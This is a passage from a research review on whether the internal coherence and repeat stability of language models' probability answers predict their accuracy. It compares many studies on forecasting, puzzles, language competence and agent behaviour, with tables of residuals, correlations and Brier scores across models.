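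They acknowledge that incoherence could have costs that studies have not found. Money is also an indirect measure of accuracy, since an incoherent forecaster may never meet anyone who exploits the mistake. They gave little weight to a study by Parker and Fischhoff, in which people who did poorly on decision problems also took more harmful risks, because it did not connect the harm to incoherence in the same domain. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to show that incoherence causes harm, but the study is still relevant evidence for the planners, who want to know whether coherence in one domain predicts results in another.

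In the most relevant study that Arkes and colleagues cite, *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. Participants estimated how common the cancer was, how often the test gave correct results for men with and without it, and how likely a man with a positive result was to have it. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was zero, and the most coherent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

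With 125 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.18 to 0.18, which excludes a correlation as strong as Ho and Budescu's. Coherence and accuracy came from the same questions here, which should make a connection easiest to find. One possible explanation is that economists know Bayes' theorem, so they can calculate the last estimate from the others and be perfectly coherent even if the others are wrong. Their coherence would then reflect training in probability rather than knowledge of cancer. A forecasting tournament covers many topics, so a mistaken belief about one has less effect on overall accuracy.

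### Expertise within a field

Specialised knowledge often helps people only in their own field. Mellers and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are well calibrated in their own domains, meaning events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. All three get frequent, clear feedback on their predictions. Parole officers, judges and investment managers have often predicted badly despite their experience. Expertise doesn't guarantee coherence either, since even statisticians sometimes neglect base rates.

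An advantage in forecasting can be narrow. Financial professionals have predicted real markets better than students, but have done about equally well on the most artificial forecasting tasks. Financial knowledge, not cognitive ability, explained the difference, so a test of general reasoning would not have identified the better market forecasters.

Superforecasters are the main exception. The tournaments covered too many topics for anyone to be an expert in all of them, and Mellers and colleagues describe the winners as generalists. Their success suggests that good habits of reasoning can make up for a lack of specialised knowledge, at least when people have time to look up the facts. But the 199 events in the 2015 analysis all occurred within two years, so a superforecaster's record is weak evidence of how accurately they would estimate coastal damage thirty years ahead.

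## Within one model: which answers and domains incoherence marks as unreliable

The planners have one model rather than a crowd of forecasters, but they can ask it thousands of questions. They could use a coherence check to find individual answers to doubt, or subjects on which the model is generally weak. Researchers have tried both uses on questions with known answers.

### Contradictions and errors in single answers

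Potash's test, from October 2026, has the most detailed results on single answers. Its questions fall into four families. The first consists of puzzles about news sources, like the one about the textile plant. In the second, an inspection log points to one of three faults in a machine. The third gives a table of counts and asks what would happen if, for example, technicians charged every battery slowly. The fourth uses claims from HoVer, a collection of statements that readers can verify only by combining several facts. Each claim appears as linked sub-claims with invented names, so models cannot answer from memory. Every family except the third comes in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses only words such as "usually".

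Each of the seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Excluding the tables, each model's answers gave 130 comparisons between a direct answer and the answer implied by the parts. The next table gives errors in log-odds. Near 50%, an error of 0.25 is about 6 percentage points, and one of 1.68 is about 34.

| Model | Rank correlation of residual and error | Average error, residual at most 0.1 | Average error, residual above 0.5 | Answers with residual above 0.5 |
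|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

The incoherent answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of the coherent ones. The ratios for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 mean little, because so few of their answers were incoherent.

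The check also found little of the error in those two models, because the more coherent a model is, the fewer of its mistakes a coherence check can find. GPT-6.1 Sol's two incoherent answers contained less than 3% of its error, and more than half of its error was in answers with residuals of 0.1 or less. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was less coherent, had 25 incoherent answers. They were 19% of its total but contained 44% of its error, so a user who double-checked them would have caught a good part of it.

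The check can single out particular answers because persistent residuals vary from item to item. The kind of item with larger residuals also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent residual was 0.36 on items that state every probability and 0.19 on verbal items, while Gemini's was 0.09 and 0.35. These figures are rough because they come from only 32 and 51 cases per model.

Occasionally a contradiction between a model's answers shows exactly what went wrong. One table lists 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Of those that technicians charged slowly, 67.35% kept more than 80% of their capacity. But the technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the older line, which did much better with it than the newer ones. If they had charged all 300 slowly, only 60.5% would have kept that much. DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly gave every part of the calculation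 that leads to 60.5%, but its direct answer was 67.35%. It had reported the rate for the batteries that technicians chose to charge slowly, instead of the rate if they had charged all of them that way.

Users can't tell from a contradiction alone which answer to keep. Across all 130 comparisons, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

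### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Some correlation between residuals and errors is bound to appear because of the triangle inequality. If the errors of the direct and implied answers are unrelated, equally large on average and normally distributed, the residual and the direct answer's error have a rank correlation of about 0.37, even if the model is no more likely to contradict itself on subjects it knows badly. Claude Haiku 5.5's correlation of 0.40 is hardly higher (95% interval 0.23 to 0.55). GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.62 is clearly higher (95% interval 0.45 to 0.76).

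That comparison is probably too strict, because a model's direct and implied answers often err in the same direction. On GPT-6.1 Sol's coherent items, both answers were off by 0.25 on average but differed from each other by at most 0.1. If the two errors correlate at 0.5, arithmetic alone produces a correlation of only about 0.17, and the intervals for all seven models lie above that.

A more serious complication is that Potash calculated each model's correlation over all its items, easy and hard together. Averaged over the models, direct answers were off by 0.09 where the prompt stated every probability and by 0.69 where it used words, partly because of how models translate words such as "usually" into numbers. The residuals were generally larger on the verbal items too. The residual could therefore correlate with error just because it separates easy items from hard ones, which people can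 often do by reading the question. These correlations don't show whether the residual picks out the worst answers among a hundred equally hard climate questions, which is what the planners would want to know.

### Answers that stay the same

Repeat stability is easier to test, because the planners would only have to ask the same question again. Many methods for scoring a model's confidence assume that an answer is more likely to be right if it resembles the model's other answers to the same question. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turned this assumption into three precise statements and tested them on eight datasets for answering questions, summarising texts and translating questions into database queries. The assumption often held, and the confidence scores they built on it could outperform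 the closest alternatives.

The reliability of a stable answer depends on the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models each question from a general exam and a medical exam ten times. Small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently. At low temperature settings, which make a model's output less random, accuracy on the consistent answers correlated with the model's overall accuracy. A weak model's stable answers are therefore wrong more often than a strong model's. If the same is true of weak and strong subjects within one model, ten identical answers about climate damage deserve less confidence than ten about elections when the model is less accurate on climate damage.

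*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from medicine. Of several small models that answered clinical questions under different prompts, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate, getting 33.0% to 43.5% correct on three datasets. It often gave the same wrong answer whatever the prompt.

### One model on different kinds of problem

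Potash's average residuals for each family show how a model's coherence changes with the kind of problem. The next table gives them in log-odds, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Kind of problem | Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 | Grok 4.7 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, probabilities stated (5) | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
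| Diagnosis, verbal (20) | 0.110 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| News sources, probabilities stated (5) | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| News sources, verbal (20) | 0.382 | 0.261 | 0.336 | 0.224 | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.152 |
| Linked claims, probabilities stated (40) | 0.376 | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.234 | 0.186 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Linked claims, verbal (40) | 0.798 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.368 | 0.307 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
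| Tables of counts (10) | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 was almost perfectly coherent on diagnosis with stated probabilities, where its residual was 0.002. The residual rose to 0.110 on verbal diagnosis and 0.798 on verbal linked claims. For probabilities near 50%, these three residuals correspond to gaps of about 0.05, 3 and 19 percentage points.

Verbal evidence does not explain most of the increase, because Haiku's residual was already 0.376 on linked claims that stated every probability. Those claims are true only if all their sub-claims are true, so the model has to combine more judgments. GLM 5.3 had the opposite weakness, with a residual of 0.275 on verbal diagnosis but only 0.109 on linked claims with stated probabilities. Coherence on one kind of problem was therefore a poor guide to coherence on another. Every model scored 0.006 or less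 on the fully specified diagnoses, so those scores could not have predicted either result.

Accuracy and coherence were both lower on the verbal versions than on the stated versions, as expected if coherence is local to a domain. But the verbal versions are also harder for everyone, so this is weak evidence that coherence is local.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up*, found that one system was least coherent in the domain where it was most accurate. The study tested two systems that sort short texts into categories, a commercial service called Jev and a publicly downloadable model called Laya, which has about 421 million parameters. Each specific label, such as "pay bill", belongs to a broad category, such as "banking". Joy asked for the probabilities of the specific labels and, separately, of the broad categories. A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels'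 probabilities. Incoherence here is the share of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two sets of probabilities agree.

| Dataset | Specific labels | Jev accuracy | Jev incoherence | Laya accuracy | Laya incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (factual questions) | 50 | 72.2% | 0.219 | 28.8% | 0.424 |
| MASSIVE (voice commands) | 60 | 83.3% | 0.257 | 23.8% | 0.689 |
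| CLINC150 (customer requests) | 150 | 91.0% | 0.349 | 23.1% | 0.587 |

Jev was more incoherent on the datasets where it was more accurate. Laya was both most accurate and most coherent on TREC, but its incoherence differed between the other two datasets even though its accuracy was about equal. Three datasets are too few for either pattern to be strong evidence of a general rule.

One of Jev's answers suggests how accuracy and incoherence can go together. For a request for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1. When Joy asked for the broad category, Jev gave the correct one, "banking", a probability of zero. It favoured "utility", which sounds right for electricity but in this dataset contains tools such as a calculator. The incoherence reflected a real error, but the error was in the broad category and would not have affected a user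 who needed only the specific label. Making the two levels agree by rebuilding all of Jev's labels from its broad categories lowered its accuracy on this dataset by 22.9 percentage points.

### The same questions in a different setting

Even within one domain, a model's coherence can change a great deal while its knowledge stays the same. In Andrews and Sarkar's basic test, the sure profit a bettor could make against GPT-OSS-120B was at least 0.001 per unit staked for 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, and at least 0.01 for six. The profit was higher when the questions were linked to one another. It was also higher when the model was shown a second stock's past returns, even when the scored questions concerned only the first stock.

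The model's forecasts also became much less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar gave it the sensible procedure of counting how often past returns fell in each bin, starting from those proportions, and then applying judgment. Simply listing the proportions in the prompt made the forecasts more coherent. Adding the company's name made them less coherent, though the effect was much smaller than that of adding a headline.

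Andrews and Sarkar tried seven remarks, including the one about the phone battery. Most raised incoherence significantly, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A gut feeling might reasonably influence a forecast, but the 14 answers should still agree with one another.

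Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model every question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced the sure profit only modestly.

Even the largest increases need not mean a noticeable loss of accuracy. Ten times the basic average would be a sure profit of about 0.02. That proves some answer is off by at least 2 percentage points, but the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is at most 0.0004. The model's accuracy might fall by more, but the contradiction alone doesn't show that.

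### Languages as domains

Languages are useful domains for this purpose because researchers can ask comparable questions in each, and models are far better at some languages than others. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in English, Russian and eight Turkic languages, four of them in two scripts. This gave 14 varieties and 154 model-variety pairs.

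They looked for signs of competence that need no answer key, including entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next pieces of text. A model's confidence might stay about the same from question to question in a language it knows well, but vary widely in an unfamiliar one. Accuracy tended to be lower when entropy varied more between questions, with a correlation of −0.54 over the 154 pairs.

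Galyukshev and Alimova combined this signal with a model's accuracy in English and Russian to predict its accuracy in a language they had left out. They also included a measure of how the model's tokenizer split text in that language into pieces, since a tokenizer trained on little text in a language breaks some of its words into single letters. Together the three signals explained 75% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 44% for a prediction based only on the model's average in other languages. The combined prediction was also right in 72% of cases about which of two languages a model handled better, compared with 50% for guessing.

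Variation in entropy contributed little to that success, since the other two signals still explained 73% without it. When Galyukshev and Alimova held out a model instead of a language, removing the entropy signal improved the prediction of accuracy from 55% to 67%. The signal also failed for models that broke off mid-answer. Gemma-2-9B answered only 9.9% of questions correctly in Tatar, yet its entropy varied unusually little there because many of its responses were too short for the variation to appear. The planners could not use this method as it stands because they have no equivalent of a tokenizer score for climate damage. Unstable processing is also different from both incoherence and repeat stability.

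Results on repeat stability itself are less encouraging. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, asked 11 models factual questions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, rewording each question several times. Their "coherence" is repeat stability, the similarity of a model's answers to different wordings. This similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.393 over all languages and 0.644 in English.

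Those correlations compare models with one another. Campese and Lauriola also give each model's scores in each language, and within single models the pattern disappears. Across the six languages, stability and accuracy correlate negatively for six models and positively for five, with correlations ranging from −0.97 for the smaller Phi4 model to 0.62 for the larger Apertus model. DeepSeek R1 32B was most accurate in Vietnamese, its least stable language, with 42.9% correct against at most 27.3% in the others.

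Six languages are too few to give a reliable correlation for any one model. The stability score may also not be comparable between languages, because it depends on how a second program rates the similarity of two answers. Campese and Lauriola suggest that Vietnamese, which has no verb conjugation, leaves less room for answers to differ. Still, for about half of these models, someone who used the score to choose which language to trust the model in would have done worse than chance. This is a real example of the pattern in the invented table of models A, B and C, where coherence helped a buyer choose a model but did not help its user choose a domain.

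### Consistency that stops at the next task

Models that work as agents, taking many actions in sequence to finish a job, can also be consistent in the sense of working in a similar way each time. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, examined 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix software faults. They described each attempt by twelve features, such as its number of steps and how often it ran into errors, and trained a program to predict success from them. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction. They scored two attempts as similar if the same features moved their predictions in the same directions, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation.

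| Agent | Average similarity, repeated attempts at one task | Average similarity, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.807 | 0.833 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.564 | 0.766 |
| Llama 405B | 0.348 | 0.071 |
| Llama 70B | 0.305 | 0.065 |
| Llama 8B | 0.319 | 0.086 |

The three Llama agents behaved fairly consistently when they repeated a task, but their approach changed almost completely from one task to the next. Testing them by repeating a single task would have made them look more predictable than they were in general.

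These agents are all from 2024 and early 2025. The gap between the Claude and Llama agents may come partly from the software that ran them, because all the Llama agents used the same framework. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the twelve features directly, without the prediction program, the gap vanished, and all six agents had similarities between 0.28 and 0.54. A consistent approach also didn't indicate success. GPT-4o, the sixth agent, scored 0.814 across all its attempts and solved 25% of its tasks, while the largest Llama agent scored 0.071 and solved 26%.

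Current models can also be unreliable in one narrow area while doing very well elsewhere. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and in every family they were right at least once in four tries. But they were consistently right, over repeated runs and variants, on an average of only 85.8% of the families.

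Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these tasks than on text and symbols. Repeating text questions would have revealed little of this weakness. The percentage partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, since they kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. They scored answers against a key, so the exam measures whether models are reliably right, not whether their answers to different questions agree.

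### Longer reasoning

Modern models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users may be able to see how long it is. If long reasoning were a sign of incoherence, the planners could use its length to flag answers without asking extra questions.

Potash found no sign that the length of a model's reasoning affects its coherence. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote only about 400 and 500 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 16,900 and came third. Models differ in many other ways, so he also compared answers within each model. Across items, the correlation between residual and reasoning length ran from −0.22 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.25 for Claude Haiku 5.5. But a hard item can increase both, so he then compared the three wordings of the same item. Those correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and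 every interval included zero.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, but they mean something different by the word. They ask each question at least 30 times and divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so it scores 0. A model that answers 98 half the time and 102 the other half is much more accurate, with a squared error of 4, but all of that error is variance, so it scores 1, the maximum incoherence.

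Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. On questions that took longer reasoning, more of the error came from variance. Since harder questions take longer, they also split the answers to each science question into halves by reasoning length. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. They found the same for software tasks, where they measured length by the number of actions. A larger reasoning budget reduced variance's share of the error, as did combining several answers, but the budget's effect was much smaller than that of natural variation in length.

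Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of the errors as the models grew. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy.

The two results are mostly compatible, because a model's answers to one question can scatter without the model systematically contradicting itself across several. Some tension remains because Potash's residuals include random variation, so they should have grown a little if longer reasoning made answers scatter more. His comparison had only 83 cases with three wordings each, and the interval for Grok 4.7 reached 0.28, so he could have missed a modest effect. His models are also newer, and his questions ask for a probability instead of a choice among options.

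The planners could measure the scatter in a model's climate estimates, but they could not calculate error-incoherence without the correct answers. A low value would not reassure them either, because a model can contradict itself and still score close to zero. GPT-OSS-120B would do so in Andrews and Sarkar's test, where it repeated its answers almost exactly, so nearly all its error would count as bias.

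## Between models on the same questions

Coherence may help a buyer choose among several models, even though it is a poor guide to which subjects one model knows best. Researchers have tested this by giving different models the same questions and comparing each model's average coherence with its average accuracy. The correlations are mostly positive and sometimes very high, but they depend heavily on which coherence checks the researchers use.

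### Forecasters from 2024

Later studies build on the work of Paleka and colleagues, who used two sets of questions about events in mid-2024: 242 from forecasting sites and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They tested most of them both with and without a prompt to reason in writing first.

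On the questions from forecasting sites, average incoherence correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 when measured by guaranteed trading profit, and at 0.85 when measured against expected random error. On the news questions, the figures were 0.49 and 0.66. (The correlations are positive because a high score is bad on both measures.)

The published plots show only 14 forecasters for the questions from forecasting sites and 12 for the news questions, and many of these are the same model prompted in two ways. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.85 runs from 0.58 to 0.95, and the interval for 0.49 includes zero.

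Paleka and colleagues also excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. They did this to avoid overstating the support for their hypothesis, since very weak forecasters such as Llama 3.1 8B without written reasoning would have strengthened the correlation. Screening models this way requires knowing the right answers, so the planners could not do it for thirty-year climate questions.

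### Fifteen newer models

Andrews and Sarkar's correlation of 0.91 comes from newer models and a single kind of question. Average sure profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. With 100 combinations of stock and date, they could reliably tell the two models apart in 101 of the 105 pairs by coherence, but in only 32 by accuracy. Where the two rankings agree, a coherence test can therefore rank models with much less data than an accuracy test.

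The Brier scores are close together because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who used that curve's probabilities for every stock would score about 0.205 on average, near the middle of the models' range. A forecaster who treated the four bins as equally likely would score 0.214. The models may therefore differ mainly in how closely their forecasts match the usual spread of returns, rather than in how well they predict individual stocks. A model that applied that spread to every question would be both coherent and relatively accurate.

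Five of the 15 models are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and five are from OpenAI. Models from the same company are likely to resemble each other in both coherence and accuracy, so these 15 provide less evidence than 15 unrelated models would.

Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, since the dates ran from August to December 2025 and several models have training data that extends beyond that. A model that remembered a day's return would be perfectly coherent and accurate on it, so memory alone could produce a correlation between coherence and accuracy. No model remembered much, because one that knew every outcome would have a Brier score of zero. But remembering one outcome in ten would lower a model's score by about 0.02, which is roughly the difference between the best and worst models. Memory cannot explain the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released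 before the first of these dates.

### How much of the correlation is forced

Both scores come from the same answers, so an incoherent model must lose some accuracy. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one of the 14 answers must move by 0.199 to make the set coherent. This would lower the total squared error by at least 0.199², or 0.040, which is about 0.003 per question. That is about 15% of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst Brier scores.

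The real amount could be much larger, because this minimum is calculated as if only one answer had to change. For a forecaster that always answers 0.5, the same calculation gives a guaranteed improvement of 0.0045 per question, but the actual guaranteed improvement is 0.036, eight times as much. If Mistral's contradictions were spread over its answers in a similar way, they could account for the entire gap.

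Among the more coherent models, arithmetic explains almost none of any agreement between the coherence and accuracy rankings, since even a sure profit of 0.02 guarantees an improvement of at most 0.0004 per question. If the rankings do agree among these models, the reason must be something about the models themselves.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, directly measured how much of a system's error follows from its inconsistency alone. They invented 1,000 small worlds in which the exact probability of an event could be calculated, and asked four systems about each event in two formats, as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between options. In one world, the right answer was 0.694, and the commercial service Jev answered 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in the other. Because these answers differ by 0.13, their average error must be at least half that, or 0.065, which is less than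 a third of the actual average error of 0.211. Across the four systems, this minimum was 11% to 52% of the actual average error.

### Which checks carry information

The correlations differ widely among the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used, which the overall figures don't show. The next table gives each rule's correlation with the Brier score, with incoherence measured first by guaranteed profit and then against expected random error. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 fails the first three rules and passes the rest.

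| Rule | Forecasting sites, profit | Forecasting sites, random error | News, profit | News, random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
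| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |

The correlation of −0.36 means that forecasters who broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions. With only 12 forecasters, that could easily be chance, and a few of the 40 correlations will be extreme anyway. The correlations also depend on the choice of score. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation for the expected-evidence rule was 0.20 with one score and 0.77 with the other, for the same answers.

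The three rules that a constant 0.5 fails had higher average correlations than the other seven, a pattern that is hard to attribute to chance. When measured by profit, the averages were 0.70 and 0.03 on the news questions, and 0.63 and 0.41 on the questions from forecasting sites. A forecaster that knows little and stays close to 50% will look coherent on negations and paraphrases but have a poor Brier score. To satisfy the conditional rule, a forecaster has to change its answers by the right amount when the question changes. The "and" rule is an exception, since it was still informative on both sets even though a constant 0.5 passes it.

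*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) shows a similar pattern with many more rules. It tested 21 openly released models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. The questions were about 240 invented business cases, such as customer complaints and security alerts, and the models' answers had to satisfy 50 rules to within 0.05. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for coherence. A program that ignored the case and spread its probability evenly over the possible answers scored 89.4, higher than every model, although it was right only as often as guessing.

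This program satisfies any rule that allows equal probabilities to stay equal, such as the rule that rewording a question should not change the answer. It breaks rules that require probabilities to add up in a particular way. For example, if two of a question's four options are merged, the merged option should get one half, but the program gives each of the three remaining options one third.

Feng does not report how each type of rule relates to accuracy, but this can be calculated from the published scores. The next table leaves out the rules about which questions share a request, because 19 of the 21 models passed all of those tests.

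| Type of rule | Score of the program that ignores the case | Rank correlation with accuracy, 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities must add up | 47 | 0.83 |
| Rewording or relabelling must not matter | 100 | 0.64 |
| A stronger claim must not be more likely than a weaker one | 100 | 0.38 |
| Adding or removing options must not change the relative odds of the rest | 100 | 0.05 |

The rules that the empty program often breaks are again the most informative about accuracy.

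Some checks are uninformative because no answer could fail them. One of Feng's rules sets a minimum for the probability that several claims are all true, but in 84% of the tests that minimum was zero or less. Other checks may measure how well a model handles awkward wording. Models passed 7% of the negation tests phrased like "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?" and 42% of those that used natural wording for the opposite. A model that misreads the awkward version may still know the answer to the original question.

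Overconfidence can also make a model look coherent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used questions that required two steps. A model should never be more confident in the whole answer than in the second step once it has been told the first. When asked to state its confidence, a Qwen model broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, largely because it stated near-total confidence in everything. When its confidence was measured by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, the same model broke the rule on 31.0% of questions.

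Sampled confidence, the less coherent measure, was far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the right one 82.5% of the time, compared with 55.9% for stated confidence and 50% for guessing. A different check did reveal the overconfidence. The model's stated confidence in competing answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average.

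### Other question sets

Potash tested seven of the newest models on questions unrelated to forecasting. Across the models, the average residual and the average error of the direct answers had a strong rank correlation, about 0.85. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average residual (0.26) but different average errors (0.73 and 0.41, respectively).

The persistent residual distinguishes Gemini, whose contradictions persisted when the wording changed, from GLM, whose contradictions mostly did not. But across all seven models it is a worse guide to error, with a rank correlation of 0.68, mainly because DeepSeek V4-Pro had one of the largest persistent residuals but the second-smallest error. Seven models are too few to establish which measure is better in general.

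Across Feng's 21 models, the rank correlation between overall coherence and accuracy was 0.64. Adding the program that ignores the case as a twenty-second model would lower it to 0.42, so the figure depends on which models are included. Raising a model's temperature can change its coherence rank, because it flattens the model's probabilities towards equality. This moves its coherence score towards 89.4 without changing which answer it ranks first.

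Chen and Li found that the ranking could reverse. Besides Jev, they tested an open model called Kev and two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one from before the later stages of its training and one from after. The first row of the next table ranks the four models by how close their probabilities for all the possible categories were to the exact probabilities. The other rows give the average size of each contradiction.

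| | Kev | Jev | Qwen, later version | Qwen, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Same event in two formats | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.113 | 0.214 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.506 | 0.093 | 0.800 | 0.116 |
| Event and the sum of its categories | 0.355 | 0.175 | 0.284 | 0.245 |
| Conditional rule | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.141 | 0.268 |

Kev was the most accurate overall but badly violated the negation rule. In judging single events, Jev was more accurate, with an average error of 0.186 against 0.294 for Kev, but Kev's answers were much more consistent across the two formats. A buyer who tested only one rule could have chosen the wrong system for either task.

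Four systems are too few to show how common such reversals are. The accuracy ranking also varied with the type of world, and Kev and Jev were each more accurate on four of the eight types. The format also caused some of the incoherence. When Chen and Li swapped the order of "yes" and "no" and the codes that stood for them, the later Qwen's average violation of the negation rule fell from 0.80 to 0.44.

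The evidence on repeat stability is mixed too. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) gave ten open models mathematics and science problems with the instructions phrased as a statement, a question, an exclamation or a command. Models whose responses were more alike across phrasings were also more accurate. But Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Harsh Raj and others that found little or no correlation between stability under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

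### How much is general capability

Better models may be better at everything, including avoiding contradictions. In Paleka and colleagues' data, the correlations between MMLU scores and forecasting error roughly limit how much this could explain. If capability, as MMLU measures it, were the only link between coherence and accuracy, the correlation between them would be the product of each one's correlation with MMLU. It could be no higher than MMLU's correlation with forecasting error, which is 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. All four overall correlations exceed these limits.

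The comparison is rough because the MMLU scores were only approximate matches for the forecasters, and MMLU does not measure everything that makes a good forecaster. The correlation of 0.55 is also uncertain, since with 14 forecasters its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.84. Differences in training dates are less of a problem. A strong model with old training data may forecast worse than a weaker, newer one, but that would weaken the correlations of forecasting error with both coherence and MMLU.

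Size is another imperfect measure of capability. Matta and colleagues compared nine models and found no clear relation between size and most of their coherence measures, though larger models were less sensitive to rewording. Larger models also tended to be more stable in Jang and colleagues' test, so the link between stability and accuracy there may partly reflect size. Among Feng's models, size and overall coherence had a rank correlation of 0.48. The most coherent of the 15 models in the stock test was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, although the others included much newer and stronger ones such as Claude Opus 5, so coherence is evidently not just another measure of capability.

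A stricter test is to compare models of similar capability. Fourteen of Feng's 21 models are decoders, the design behind most chatbots, and all of them were between 82.4% and 89.2% accurate. The other seven use different designs, and most of those were both less accurate and less coherent. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy is 0.64 across all 21 models but 0.27 among the decoders alone. The three most accurate models, all at 89.1% or 89.2%, ranked seventh, tenth and fifteenth of the 21 on coherence. This is close to what we would expect if general capability or model design produced most of the correlation.

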